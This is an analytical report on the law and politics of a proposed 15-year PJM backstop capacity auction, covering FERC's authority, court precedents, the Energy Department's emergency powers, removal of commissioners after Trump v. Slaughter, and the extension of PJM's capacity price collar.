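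The law is clearer for future auctions. In February 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule that excluded energy-efficiency projects from PJM's capacity auctions, starting with the one for 2026/2027. The court found no conflict with the filed-rate doctrine (Troutman Energy Report, *DC Circuit Upholds PJM's Sunset of EER Participation in Capacity Auctions*, 2026).

The White House and the governors mainly asked for a new purchase and for price limits in later auctions, so the doctrine was not an obstacle to those requests. It would have been an obstacle if they had tried to reprice the December 2025 auction.

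The doctrine would also protect the winners of 15-year contracts. If FERC later decided that customers were paying too much, it would have to use section 206 and could generally lower only future payments. The Supreme Court has set a stricter test for contracts that companies negotiate freely, which lets FERC override the price only if it harms the public interest. It is less clear whether prices from a PJM procurement would receive the same protection.

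### Can FERC approve a 15-year capacity purchase?

Three court rulings make it difficult for an opponent to win by arguing that a purchase reserved for new plants amounts to regulating power plants, which section 201 leaves to the states. However, none of the rulings concerned a purchase quite like this one.

In *Connecticut Department of Public Utility Control v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2009), Connecticut challenged FERC's power to review the total amount of capacity that New England's grid operator required. The state argued that a higher requirement forced companies to build plants. The D.C. Circuit held that FERC could review the requirement because it affected wholesale capacity charges and did not directly regulate any plant.

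The court noted that utilities could meet a higher requirement by buying capacity from other regions or by paying customers to cut their use. States could still refuse to allow new plants, although their residents might pay more for capacity. Connecticut had also conceded that FERC could set capacity prices high enough to encourage construction. The court thought it had little choice, because a 1978 ruling had upheld FERC's review of charges on utilities that were short of capacity, even though the charges were meant to make those utilities obtain more.

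This reasoning favors the backstop. If FERC can approve a price intended to attract new plants, it can probably approve one that lasts 15 years. A purchase limited to new capacity leaves buyers fewer alternatives than New England's requirement did, but developers can still decline to bid and states can refuse permits.

One weakness of the Connecticut ruling is that the judges relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, to defer to FERC's view of its own powers. The Court said that it was not calling earlier decisions based on *Chevron* into question, but judges facing a new issue about the backstop would have to interpret the Act themselves.

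*FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016) gives FERC stronger support, because the Supreme Court did not rely on *Chevron* to decide how far FERC's powers reached. FERC had required grid operators to pay electricity users for cutting demand, in many cases at the same price that generators received. Power producers objected that the users were retail customers and so fell under state authority. The Court upheld the rule, holding that FERC can regulate practices that directly affect wholesale rates, even if retail prices change as a result, but cannot regulate retail sales.

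A 15-year contract for capacity sold to PJM would seem to pass that test, because it would set a wholesale price and PJM would recover the cost from load-serving entities. FERC would find it harder to defend an order that set a data center's retail bill.

Three months later, in *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing, LLC* (2016), the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland program that required utilities to sign 20-year contracts with the developer of a new gas plant in PJM. The developer sold its capacity in PJM's auction, but the contracts guaranteed it a different price. Economists Incorporated's *The Supreme Court Rules on the Scope of Federal Energy Regulation* gives the example of a contract price of $130 per megawatt-day. If the auction cleared at $150, the developer would pay the utilities the extra $20. If it cleared at $110, the utilities would pay the developer $20.

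The Court held that Maryland had unlawfully set its own wholesale price in place of the one FERC had approved. The plant received the guarantee only if its capacity cleared PJM's auction, which tied the state's payment to a federally regulated sale. The Court did not rule out other kinds of state help, such as tax incentives, direct subsidies or state-owned plants.

Maryland's program failed in *Hughes* because the state had set the price. If PJM put 15-year contracts in its tariff and FERC accepted them, the price would have federal approval. *Hughes* therefore does not prevent the backstop, but it makes it harder for states to offer similar guarantees.

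The history of the Maryland case also provides an argument against the backstop. Around 2009, Maryland asked FERC to extend a price guarantee for certain new plants in PJM from three years to ten. FERC refused because it thought longer guarantees would unfairly favor new plants over existing ones. It said both "should receive the same price" because PJM needed both to keep the system reliable.

That was a judgment about good market design, not a limit on FERC's authority, so FERC can change its mind if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons. The capacity shortfall gives it a reason it did not have in 2009, but existing plant owners can still quote FERC's own words against a 15-year offer that excludes them.

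### Rehearing and appeal

A company or state agency that objects to a FERC order must ask FERC for a rehearing within 30 days of the order before it can go to court. The request must normally include every argument the objector wants the judges to consider. FERC usually refuses new evidence at this stage, especially if the objector could have supplied it earlier.

If FERC does not act on the request within 30 days, the objector can treat it as denied and has 60 days to appeal. FERC updated its rules on such unanswered requests in Order No. 920, issued on November 19, 2026. Objectors can appeal to the D.C. Circuit or to the appeals court for the area where the utility is based. PJM is based near Philadelphia, so that court is the Third Circuit.

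The judges decide whether FERC acted within the law, considered the evidence and explained its decision. If FERC failed any of these tests, they normally return the case to it and may also cancel the order, but they do not write a replacement market rule.

A FERC order usually stays in force during rehearing and appeal unless FERC or a court suspends it. PJM could therefore sign backstop contracts before a court ruled on them. The *NRG* decision came more than four years after FERC's original order, partly because FERC took until October 2015 to deny rehearing. The 30-day limit now prevents much of that delay, but the Third Circuit still took about a year to overturn FERC's February 2023 decision on the Delmarva auction. A developer with a 15-year contract might have to order turbines and borrow money before knowing whether the courts would uphold the contract.

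## Can the White House or the Energy Department order the auction?

Neither the White House nor the Department of Energy appears to have the power to order PJM to hold the auction. The department can propose rules to FERC, and in an emergency it can order existing power plants to run. The president chooses FERC's members and can probably now dismiss them at will, but FERC would still have to order any change to PJM's tariff.

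### The National Energy Dominance Council

Trump's executive order of February 14, 2025, *Establishing the National Energy Dominance Council* (Federal Register, 2025), created the council with Burgum as chair, Wright as vice chair, and 17 other officials as members. FERC's chairman is not among them, although the president can add the heads of other agencies.

The council advises the president. It recommends an energy strategy, suggests how agencies could use their existing powers, and helps the government and energy companies cooperate. It may also consult state officials, so discussing an auction with governors was within its role. Federal agencies must give the council information and help on request, as far as the law allows, but PJM is a private company and has no such duty. The order also leaves every agency's legal authority unchanged, including FERC's authority over PJM's tariff.

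As interior secretary, Burgum has no power over wholesale electricity markets. Wright has some as energy secretary, but the Statement did not use them.

### Rules the Secretary can propose but not adopt

FERC is formally part of the Department of Energy but makes its own decisions. The Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977 treats FERC as an independent regulatory agency and bars the rest of the department from supervising its members.

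Section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act lets the Secretary of Energy propose rules on anything within FERC's jurisdiction and set a reasonable deadline for a decision. FERC must consider the proposal and take final action, but the U.S. Code's *Initiation of rulemaking procedures before Commission* gives it "exclusive jurisdiction" over the outcome. The law firm Gibson Dunn notes in *Secretary of Energy Directs FERC to Initiate Rulemaking* that FERC does not have to adopt the proposal.

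On October 23, 2025, Wright used section 403 to ask FERC to take charge of how data centers and other large loads connect to the transmission system, an area FERC had traditionally stayed out of. He argued in his letter, *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (Department of Energy, 2025), that direct connections to interstate lines fell "squarely within the Commission's jurisdiction". He attached an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which invites comments before an agency drafts a rule, and asked for final action by April 30, 2026.

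FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments and missed the deadline. On April 16, the commissioners promised in *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (FERC, 2026) to act by the end of June. The Act sets no penalty for being late, and Wright's deputy, James Danly, welcomed the new date (Camacho, 2026, *FERC presses on with closely watched data center rulemaking*).

On June 18, FERC ordered PJM and five other grid operators to defend or reform their rules on large loads. The orders neither changed any tariff nor told the operators which rules to adopt, as the law firm Foley & Lardner explained in *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. The Department of Energy (2026) still praised FERC for addressing "Secretary Wright's directive". Wright had put the issue on FERC's agenda, but the commissioners chose their own timetable and legal route.

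In September 2017, an earlier secretary, Rick Perry, used section 403 to propose that certain grid operators, including PJM, guarantee that power plants with 90 days of fuel on site would recover their costs. Most eligible plants were coal or nuclear. FERC unanimously rejected the plan in January 2018, although Trump had appointed four of the five commissioners. They found that the evidence did not show the existing market rules to be unlawful, which section 206 of the Federal Power Act requires before FERC can replace them.

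A proposal for a backstop auction would face the same test. Section 403 also covers only rules "of general applicability", so Wright would probably have to propose a backstop for grid operators in general. If FERC agreed, PJM would still need to write and file its own tariff changes. That process would have been very unlikely to produce an auction by September 2026, the Statement's target date.

### Emergency orders to PJM

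Energy Secretary Wright can give PJM direct orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, but only in wartime or an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of electricity or power plants. He can then require temporary connections between facilities, or order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity, without first holding a hearing.

Section 202(c) protects plant owners from penalties if obeying an emergency order makes them break limits on a plant's pollution or operating hours. An order that may conflict with environmental rules can last no more than 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it.

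Earlier secretaries used this power mainly for storms, heat waves and similar threats. Since May 2025, Wright has also used it to keep plants from closing. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists coal plants in Washington state, Indiana, Michigan and Colorado.

In PJM, he used it for two units at the Eddystone power station near Philadelphia, which run on gas or oil and have a combined capacity of about 760 MW. Their owner, Constellation, planned to retire them on May 31, 2025. The day before, the department ordered PJM and Constellation to keep them available. It acted on its own initiative and without notice, according to a challenge by the Natural Resources Defense Council (2025) and four other groups. The department has since issued further orders for the same units, including one that ran until November 20, 2026 (Department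 of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026).

PJM itself asked for a different order on September 1, 2026, and the Department of Energy issued it the same day. The department told PJM to run certain plants as needed to keep the grid reliable. It also allowed PJM to call on backup generators as a last resort before or during a level 3 energy emergency, when a grid operator is cutting off customers or is about to.

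| Order | In effect | Who initiated it | What it required or allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202-25-4 | May 30 to August 28, 2025 | The department | Keep the Eddystone units available |
| 202-26-40 | August 23 to November 20, 2026 | The department | Keep the Eddystone units available and limit the cost of running them |
| 202-26-41 | September 1 to 8, 2026 | PJM | Run certain plants as needed and use backup generators as a last resort |

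Electricity customers pay to keep plants open. Under Section 202(c), the companies affected by an order can agree on payment, and if they don't, the government can set just and reasonable terms. In August 2025, FERC accepted a PJM rule that spreads the cost of keeping Eddystone open across the region.

The costs can be large even for a single plant. In a court hearing about the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, a lawyer for its operator, Consumers Energy, said the net cost of Wright's orders was $43 million so far. The company wanted to recover its costs from Midwestern consumers, and opponents of the orders thought the true cost was much higher, according to Inside Climate News.

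### Could an emergency order create a 15-year contract?

The Energy Department could argue that PJM's capacity shortfall is itself an emergency, since section 202(c) mentions a shortage of generating facilities. It made a similar case for Eddystone in its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing*, which found an emergency in PJM "due to a shortage of facilities for the generation of electric energy". *DOE Order No. 202-26-33*, issued on June 30, 2026, quotes a report's warning that the nation's grid will be unable to meet projected demand from factories and data centers without "decisive intervention".

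Even if a court accepted that argument, section 202(c) would probably not allow the auction. It lets the Secretary order companies to generate or move electricity, but it does not mention building plants or signing long-term contracts to finance them. A company cannot follow an order to generate from a plant that does not exist. The section's payment terms cover the cost of carrying out an order, but do not guarantee a developer enough revenue to borrow against.

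The 90-day limit would also be a problem, because covering 15 years would take about 61 consecutive orders and a future secretary could decline to issue the next one. An order that didn't conflict with environmental law could last longer, but it would still have to respond to an emergency.

The D.C. Circuit read the emergency power narrowly in the Campbell case. Shortly before the plant was due to retire in May 2025, Wright ordered it to keep running (*Notice & Comment*, *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed*). On September 11, 2026, the judges ruled 3–0 that the department had exceeded its authority (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*).

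The court objected that such a broad definition of an emergency would encourage "frequent federal interventions" with no basis in the Act (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). The department tried to overturn the decision, but the court turned it down in December (Howland, 2026, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*).

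The ruling struck down an order for a Michigan plant outside PJM's market, so it did not directly cancel the Eddystone orders, but it gives their opponents a strong precedent. The September 1 order is easier to defend because PJM asked for it and it lasted only eight days. A 15-year purchase of capacity from unbuilt plants would stretch the word "emergency" much further than the order the court rejected.

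Trump's January 2025 declaration of a national energy emergency directs agencies to use the emergency powers they already have. It does not expand section 202(c) to include ordering an auction.

### Appointments and White House oversight

The president has more influence over FERC than over PJM. FERC commissioners serve five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. In April 2026, three were Republicans and two were Democrats.

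The president also chooses which commissioner is chairman, without another Senate vote. The chairman runs the staff and strongly influences which cases FERC takes up and when, but has only one vote on the outcome. Wright addressed his October 2025 letter to David Rosner, a Democrat, as chairman. Trump then gave the post to Swett, a Republican.

On February 18, 2025, four days after creating the council, Trump signed Executive Order 14215 to increase his control over independent agencies, including FERC. The order requires these agencies to consult the White House about their priorities and submit significant draft regulations to it for review. The review covers rules that apply generally, so it probably does not cover a FERC order that concerns only PJM's tariff.

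Perhaps more important, the order also directs agency staff to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. If Trump decided that the Federal Power Act let FERC impose a backstop auction, FERC's staff would have to take that position, though the courts would still interpret the Act for themselves.

### What changed with *Trump v. Slaughter*

Under the Department of Energy Organization Act, the president can remove a FERC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. That protection probably no longer holds after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026.

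The case began in March 2025, when Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law. He said her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities but did not accuse her of misconduct. The Court sided with him 6–3 and overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect such officials from being fired without cause. It reasoned that the agency exercises executive power when it enforces laws against private parties, so the president must be able to remove its leaders.

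In a separate case the same day, the Court upheld for-cause removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve. It made no such exception for FERC, which also writes binding rules and can fine companies. Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) treats FERC's commissioners as covered by the *Slaughter* ruling.

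Lawyers and former officials disagree about how much the ruling will affect FERC's decisions. Scott Segal of the law firm Bracewell (2026) expected it to "lash FERC closer to administration priorities", even if Trump fired nobody. In *Supreme Court tees up new test of FERC's political independence* (Farah, 2026), Mark Christie, a Republican former FERC chairman, agreed with the ruling but asked whether the executive branch would now tell FERC how to decide a rate case.

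The backstop is a contested case, and FERC's rules prohibit privately lobbying commissioners about such cases. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told Farah that a president might argue that limits on his contacts with commissioners were unconstitutional. Swett said the *Slaughter* ruling did not affect the limits, because they rest on the parties' right to a fair process. No court has decided whether they bind the president after that ruling.

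Firing commissioners would be a clumsy way to get an auction. FERC generally needs three members to act, and the Senate must confirm replacements. If Trump dismissed three of the five, FERC could not order PJM to do anything, although a proposal PJM had already filed could take effect without a decision. If he replaced opponents with supporters, the new majority would still need evidence that PJM's existing rules were unlawful. A court could overturn an order based only on the president's wishes.

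The threat of dismissal matters more where the law gives FERC a choice, such as whether to open a case against PJM or which issues to take up first. But commissioners may agree with the White House without being threatened. *Energy regulator dives into fight over data center connections* (Tamborrino and Kirkland, 2026) reports that FERC's June orders on large loads, issued 11 days before *Slaughter*, were unanimous.

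### The department's statement of October 8, 2026

After FERC's September order on the backstop, the Energy Department joined the case to support it. Section 405 of the Department of Energy Organization Act gives the Secretary the right to intervene in any FERC proceeding. The Secretary must follow the same procedural rules as other participants, and FERC must treat them all fairly. Intervening therefore lets the department argue its position but gives it no vote in FERC's decision.

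Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, called the Energy Department's filing a "rare filing". The department wanted PJM to be able to track whether new projects enter service or are delayed, reduced or canceled. This tracking was meant to help assign the cost of new generation to the customers responsible for it.

*Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026), a Department of Energy statement issued the same day, backed an urgent purchase of capacity. The department wanted large electricity users to pay for the plants and infrastructure needed to serve them, but to be free to build or buy that capacity themselves. It also asked PJM to use accurate and transparent demand figures. It described FERC's recommendations as consistent with Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, under which large users are supposed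 to cover these costs.

The statement "urges" PJM to comply promptly with FERC's order, but any duty to comply came from FERC. The August order on Eddystone, by contrast, "directs" PJM to keep two units available. PJM could face penalties for disobeying the Eddystone order while it was in force, but not for rejecting the department's advice about the backstop.

Officials had blurred this distinction in January, when Burgum spoke of "demanding immediate reform" (Behr, 2026, *White House, states plunge into power market politics*). FERC took their demands seriously. In its April order on large loads, it listed the Statement among the developments it had followed closely, and on the same day Swett criticized PJM for planning a later auction than the signatories had requested.

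## How did the price limits in the proposal become binding?

On January 16, 2026, the White House and the governors asked PJM to extend its price collar. PJM's board chose to propose the extension, FERC accepted the proposal under section 205, and the extension became binding 102 days after the request. This request was easier to meet than the one for the emergency auction because FERC had already approved the same limits for the two previous base auctions.

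### How PJM's demand curve sets the price

Before each auction, PJM draws a demand curve, which gives the highest price it will pay for each quantity of capacity on behalf of load-serving entities. This price is high when capacity is scarce and falls as the surplus grows, because each extra megawatt then adds less to reliability. The clearing price is the price at which the sellers' offers, ranked from lowest to highest, meet the curve. If the offers run out before they meet the curve, PJM uses the curve's price for the total amount offered, according to Troutman Energy Report.

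The height of the curve depends mainly on the net cost of new entry. This is the amount a standard new plant would need to earn from the capacity market in its first year, on top of its expected profits from selling electricity and related services.

A hypothetical region needs 100,000 MW of capacity. Its demand curve is flat at $500 per megawatt-day up to 99,000 MW, falls in a straight line to $150 at 101,500 MW, and reaches zero at 104,500 MW. The bends are at the same percentages of the requirement as in PJM's curve for 2026/2027, according to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions and Dismissing Complaint* (2025). In this example, every seller would accept less than $75, so the price depends only on how much capacity they offer.

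| Capacity offered (MW) | Price without a collar ($ per MW-day) | Price with a collar of $175 to $325 |
|---|---|---|
| 98,000 | 500 | 325 |
| 100,000 | 360 | 325 |
| 101,000 | 220 | 220 |
| 103,000 | 75 | 175 |

At 98,000 MW, the ceiling saves customers about $17 million a day and the region loses no capacity. But if the owner of an additional 500 MW plant wanted $400, the ceiling would force PJM to turn down capacity it would otherwise buy, even though the region is short. At 103,000 MW, the floor makes customers pay $175 for capacity that the curve would have priced at $75.

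PJM's tariff sets the underlying price limits at $138.25 and $256.75 a day per megawatt of a plant's full capacity. PJM divides them by the reference plant's reliability rating to get the limits for unforced capacity. The ceiling differed between the last two auctions in 2025 because a rating of 78% gives $329.17 and a rating of 77% gives $333.44. The owner of a 100 MW reference plant would have earned $25,675 a day in both auctions.

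### Pennsylvania's complaint and the first collar

The collar began as a settlement with Shapiro. After capacity prices jumped for 2025/2026, some utilities' customers faced bill increases of around 20%, Utility Dive reported. On December 30, 2024, Shapiro and Pennsylvania filed a section 206 complaint arguing that PJM's price ceiling was unlawfully high. They estimated that the ceiling could cost customers up to $20.4 billion over two delivery years without bringing them more capacity, because developers could not connect new plants in time.

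Shapiro asked FERC to cut the ceiling to 1.5 times the net cost of new entry. FERC later put that cost at $214, which would have made the ceiling about $321. In the settlement, PJM agreed to propose lowering the ceiling from about $500 to about $325. It also agreed to propose a floor of about $175, where there had been none, which would guarantee power producers a minimum price.

PJM filed the proposal under section 205 in February 2025, for the 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 auctions only. FERC accepted the proposal on April 21 and dismissed the complaint, so it never had to decide whether the old ceiling was unlawful. FERC reasoned that demand was growing unusually fast while new plants faced long delays, and that the collar would give customers and plant owners more certainty until PJM finished reviewing its demand curve. It also noted that the ceiling was 52% above the net cost of new entry.

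The price floor was harder to defend than the cap. PJM had lowered the maximum price by $175 and raised the minimum by the same amount. North Carolina's regulators objected that this symmetry didn't justify making customers pay more than the market required. When FERC upheld the floor on rehearing, Commissioner Lindsay See dissented. She argued that the floor implied customers would pay $175 for any amount of capacity, however little the last megawatt added to reliability.

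PJM answered that the price floor would probably never matter because capacity was so scarce. This proved right in both auctions, which cleared at the price ceiling. Energy Central's *A Freezing Summer in Valley Forge* cites a PJM simulation in which the first auction would have cleared at $388.57 without the ceiling.

### The demand curve FERC approved in January 2026

PJM finished its review and filed a new demand curve in November 2025. FERC approved it in January 2026, starting with the 2028/2029 auction. In a concurrence, Commissioner David Rosner praised PJM for winning the support of a supermajority of its stakeholders. The new curve would have allowed prices of up to about $550, with no floor.

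PJM's independent market monitor wanted a lower ceiling. In the 2025 case, it had argued for 1.5 times the net cost of new entry. PJM now estimated that cost at $289, so the monitor's formula would give about $434. In March 2026, the monitor went further and supported keeping the ceiling at $325, according to PJM (2026). It still opposed the floor, arguing that plants might earn enough from selling electricity to need no capacity payment.

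| Price level for 2028/2029 | $ per MW-day |
|---|---|
| Ceiling of the approved curve | About 550 |
| 1.5 times the net cost of new entry | About 434 |
| Approved curve when supply just meets the target | About 420 |
| Collar's ceiling | About 325 |
| Net cost of new entry | 289 |
| Collar's floor | About 175 |

Extending the collar at the same prices made it much more restrictive because the estimated cost of a new plant had risen. The ceiling was only 12% above the net cost of new entry, compared with 52% in 2025. When FERC approved the new curve, it said prices should rise above that cost in years when supply is tight so that they average out to it over time. Under the collar, it would take more than three years at the ceiling to make up for one year at the floor.

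### From the board's question to FERC's order

On January 16, the day of the White House announcement, PJM's board asked for feedback on extending the price collar. It received hundreds of comments, some of which appear in PJM's *Board Questions re Capacity Auction Price Collar Stakeholder Survey Responses* (2026). Many households and environmental groups wanted a ceiling of $325 or less and no floor. Exelon supported the existing collar, as did the power producer Talen, at least until PJM had set up the backstop auction. Another producer, Alpha Generation, wanted a ceiling of $420 and a wider package of reforms.

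On February 12, the board decided to seek the extension for the 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 auctions. PJM's *Board Decision on Price Collar for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 Capacity Auctions* (2026) described the Statement as additional feedback. PJM later told FERC that the board had "exercised its independent authority", but also that the support of federal and state policymakers deserved "considerable deference".

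Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced the next day that the board had extended the cap, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Moore Locks in PJM Price Cap Through 2030* (2026), though the board had only decided to ask FERC for the extension. Moore repeated the estimate that customers would save $27 billion. If PJM bought about 150,000 MW in each auction, cutting the price from $550 to $325 would save about $25 billion across the two auctions, so the estimate seems to assume that both would otherwise have cleared at or near the maximum price.

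PJM consulted the Members Committee on February 19 and the transmission owners on February 20, and filed the proposal on February 27 in docket ER26-1556. It asked for the same price floor and ceiling as before. According to Troutman Energy Report's *PJM Seeks Extension of Price Collar for Capacity Auctions* (2026), PJM argued that the collar would keep prices stable while PJM ran the backstop and reviewed its markets, and that the floor would reassure investors that interventions would not all favor customers.

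PJM's tariff required it to post certain demand curves by March 31, before FERC was due to rule. If PJM had posted them without the collar and changed them later, opponents could have invoked the filed-rate doctrine, as they did over the Delmarva auction. So PJM asked for permission to wait until May 5, and FERC agreed on March 25 in its *Order Granting Waiver Request* (2026).

Opponents disagreed about what was wrong with the proposal. Vistra wanted a ceiling of about $420, while the utility Duquesne Light wanted a range of $94 to $175. Constellation, which had supported the first collar, joined another producer in objecting to its use for 2029/2030, because nobody had studied how the auctions and the backstop would affect each other. PJM replied that this uncertainty was a reason to keep prices stable. It also pointed out that FERC did not need to consider the alternatives in a section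 205 case.

FERC accepted the extension on April 28, 60 days after the filing. Troutman Energy Report says FERC found that the collar would still signal a need for more capacity while protecting customers from higher prices. FERC also relied on the extension's time limit, since PJM was considering broader reforms. Camacho (2026), in *FERC extends PJM electricity price cap into 2030*, called the decision a win for the White House and the governors.

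Rosner voted for the extension but did not think it could solve the shortage. In his FERC concurrence, he warned that without changes to PJM's rules and to state permitting and procurement, the extension would "only make the situation in PJM more challenging". He pointed to the planned backstop as a way to finance plants soon, and to the support of all 13 governors.

The collar then applied to the auction that closed in July, which cleared at the ceiling, and to the one PJM had scheduled to close on December 15, the American Public Power Association reported. The approved curve takes effect without a collar for 2030/2031, unless PJM proposes another extension and FERC accepts it.

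### Does a ceiling stop companies from building?

Power producers argue that the ceiling keeps prices too low to pay for new plants. In the board's survey, Big Sandy Peaker Plant and two other plant owners cited analyses by the Brattle Group, PJM's consultant, that put the price needed for new capacity above $325. They said developers would build only if they expected the low prices to be temporary, and that an extension would make borrowing more expensive.

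Exelon replied in the same survey that little new generation was likely to come online before 2030, with or without a ceiling. The two auctions were due about 23 and 29 months before their delivery years, instead of the usual three years. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel told FERC that supply chain problems and connection delays were also holding back new supply, and that PJM had fallen short despite record prices. If developers cannot respond in time, a higher price mostly raises payments to the owners of existing plants.

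That is a good argument about large new plants, but other kinds of capacity can respond faster. PJM expected higher prices to attract upgrades, reopened plants, customers willing to cut demand and projects already close to completion. It also conceded that a small amount of capacity might go to neighboring regions. The ceiling kept about 800 MW out of the December 2025 auction, so the immediate loss was probably small.

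PJM's position was not entirely consistent. In February, it doubted that the next auctions would attract much new capacity, so it saw little need for higher prices. In April, it argued against Duquesne's lower ceiling by pointing out that some developers had already made binding commitments to offer new plants.

The greater risk is to investment after 2030, because developers could reasonably expect another extension of the price limits the next time prices rise. PJM acknowledged that developers look at the prices they expect over many years, not at the result of one auction. By that reasoning, a brief ceiling should do little harm if investors believe it will end. But Shapiro had called the first floor "strictly temporary", and PJM had justified the first collar as a bridge to the new demand curve. When the curve was ready, PJM proposed to override it for two more auctions.

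A higher ceiling would not necessarily solve this problem, because developers also have to believe that high prices will last. East Kentucky Power Cooperative, a utility that opposed both collars, cited a Brattle figure of $870 per megawatt-day. PJM correctly objected that this was the price a new gas plant would need if high prices lasted only five years, and that Brattle had not recommended it as a ceiling. Still, attracting new plants could be that expensive if investors do not trust high prices to last. A 15-year contract could give a developer the certainty it needs at a lower annual price.

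The ceiling can also hide where new plants are most needed. In the last auction before the collar, prices reached $466.35 in part of Maryland and $444.26 in Dominion's area of Virginia, compared with $269.92 in most of the region. Pennsylvania state senator Gene Yaw (2026) told FERC that the uniform ceiling had suppressed these differences, leaving Pennsylvanians to pay more while Virginia and Maryland paid less. PJM answered that prices could still vary when transmission lines limited imports. They can vary below the ceiling, but once the whole region reaches it, prices cannot rise further in the areas with the worst shortages.

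## How did PJM's board and members turn the auction into a filing?

PJM's board called for a backstop purchase on the same day as the White House and the governors, but PJM did not file a proposal until July 31. In the meantime, PJM's staff planned the auction for March 2027, and the board moved it up to September after FERC's chairman objected. The board also rejected the only backstop design PJM's members had endorsed, because that design relied on voluntary purchases.

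### What the board decided on January 16

The backstop was one of six main decisions in the PJM board's letter of January 16, which concluded the fast-path process on large new customers. The board shared most of the signatories' aims but promised less.

| Subject | What the Statement asked for | What the board decided |
|---|---|---|
| Backstop auction | Begin by September 2026 | Start work on a design immediately, with no auction date |
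| Length of contracts | 15 years | Left open |
| Consultation on the backstop | No further fast path | Talks with members, starting on January 22 |
| Price collar | Extend it for two auctions | Ask for comments before January 30 |
| Connecting new plants | Studies of 150 days or less | A new ten-month track for up to ten projects a year |
| Market reform | New rules in time for the May 2027 auction | Analysis in the first half of 2026, then talks with members |

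The ten-month track was for plants of more than 250 MW that could be running within three years of applying. FERC accepted it in June, according to the *PJM Bulletin*, a newsletter from the clean-energy trade group Advanced Energy United.

The board wanted to consult members because the existing backstop rules left much undecided, including a maximum price, a definition of new capacity and a way to rank offers. A mistake could cost customers money for 15 years. These were good reasons to consult, but they don't fully explain why the process took six months.

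The board was also wary of making PJM a permanent buyer of power plants. It called the backstop a transitional measure and asked staff to look for a more durable way to attract investment as part of the wider market review.

FERC had asked about the backstop before the White House did. In December 2025, it found that PJM's tariff lacked clear rules for data centers located beside power plants and told PJM to report on how it might use the backstop. PJM filed that report on January 20, and the board cited FERC's request as a reason to move faster. The December auction had also just fallen short, so the board had grounds to act even without the Statement.

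### From September to March and back

In February, PJM was discussing designs with stakeholders and aiming to hold the auction in September, the date the signatories wanted, according to RTO Insider's *connect and manage* (2026), a page of news summaries. In the April 8 letter that opened the backstop fast path, Mills (2026) scheduled the members' vote for May 27 and a FERC filing for early June. On April 10, PJM's staff proposed holding the auction in March 2027 instead.

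The staff's plan, set out in PJM's *Critical Issue Fast Path*, had two phases. In the first, from September 2026 to March 2027, PJM and its consultant, Charles River Associates, would introduce data centers and other buyers to companies planning new plants. The two sides would negotiate their own contracts. In the second, PJM would hold an auction for whatever capacity was still missing.

The initial target was about 15 GW, the growth in demand PJM expected from large customers between the summers of 2026 and 2029. Utilities could raise or lower their share of it. Contracts would run from two to 15 years, and plants had to be operating by June 2031.

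The delay was meant to give developers and large customers time to negotiate private contracts. They had told PJM that they preferred these contracts, which let the two sides tailor the price and share the risks. PJM had been advised that they would need six months to negotiate. Holding the auction last would also let PJM see how much it still needed to buy.

Swett said in April that she was "perplexed" by the March date because the administration and the governors had asked for September. In mid-May, she suggested that PJM might be "too big to function", according to Utility Dive. The following week, the board moved the auction to September in a letter dated May 19.

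Paula Conboy, who had replaced Mills as the board's chair, wrote that waiting until 2027 "presents a heightened reliability risk" (quoted in Acharya, 2026, *PJM moves up ‘backstop’ reliability auction to September*). But the staff had already forecast a large and growing shortage when they proposed the March date. FERC's criticism was the more obvious change between April and May. Analysts at Jefferies also thought so, telling clients they were not surprised by PJM's "swift response".

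Because of the new date, private contracting would run alongside the auction instead of before it. PJM would also stop trying to cover demand growth through 2029 and buy only enough to fill the gap in its next base auction, for 2028/2029. That gap turned out to be less than half of the April target.

Advanced Energy United reported that PJM and nearly all its stakeholders had preferred the slower plan. Under the faster one, PJM could buy capacity for a data center whose owner was about to sign a private contract. PJM responded by reducing the auction target to account for contracts that companies had already signed, but many negotiations would still be under way when the auction began.

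The board also merged the backstop talks with separate talks about cutting power to large customers during shortages. It reasoned that data center owners would want to know whether paying for new capacity would protect them from those cuts. The merger pushed the members' vote back to June 30.

### Thirteen proposals and one winner

Members voted on 13 backstop proposals and 11 plans for cutting power to large customers. According to PJM's *Agenda* (2026), the sponsors who presented to the board that morning included PJM's staff, its market monitor, state consumer advocates and American Municipal Power, which supplies city-owned utilities.

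Utilities including Exelon, Dominion, PPL and Duquesne Light joined with the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, to propose the main alternative to the staff's backstop. Under their plan, as Utility Dive described it, load-serving entities and possibly data centers would tell PJM how much new capacity they wanted. PJM would buy that amount in a one-time auction, and the load-serving entities would bill their large customers for it.

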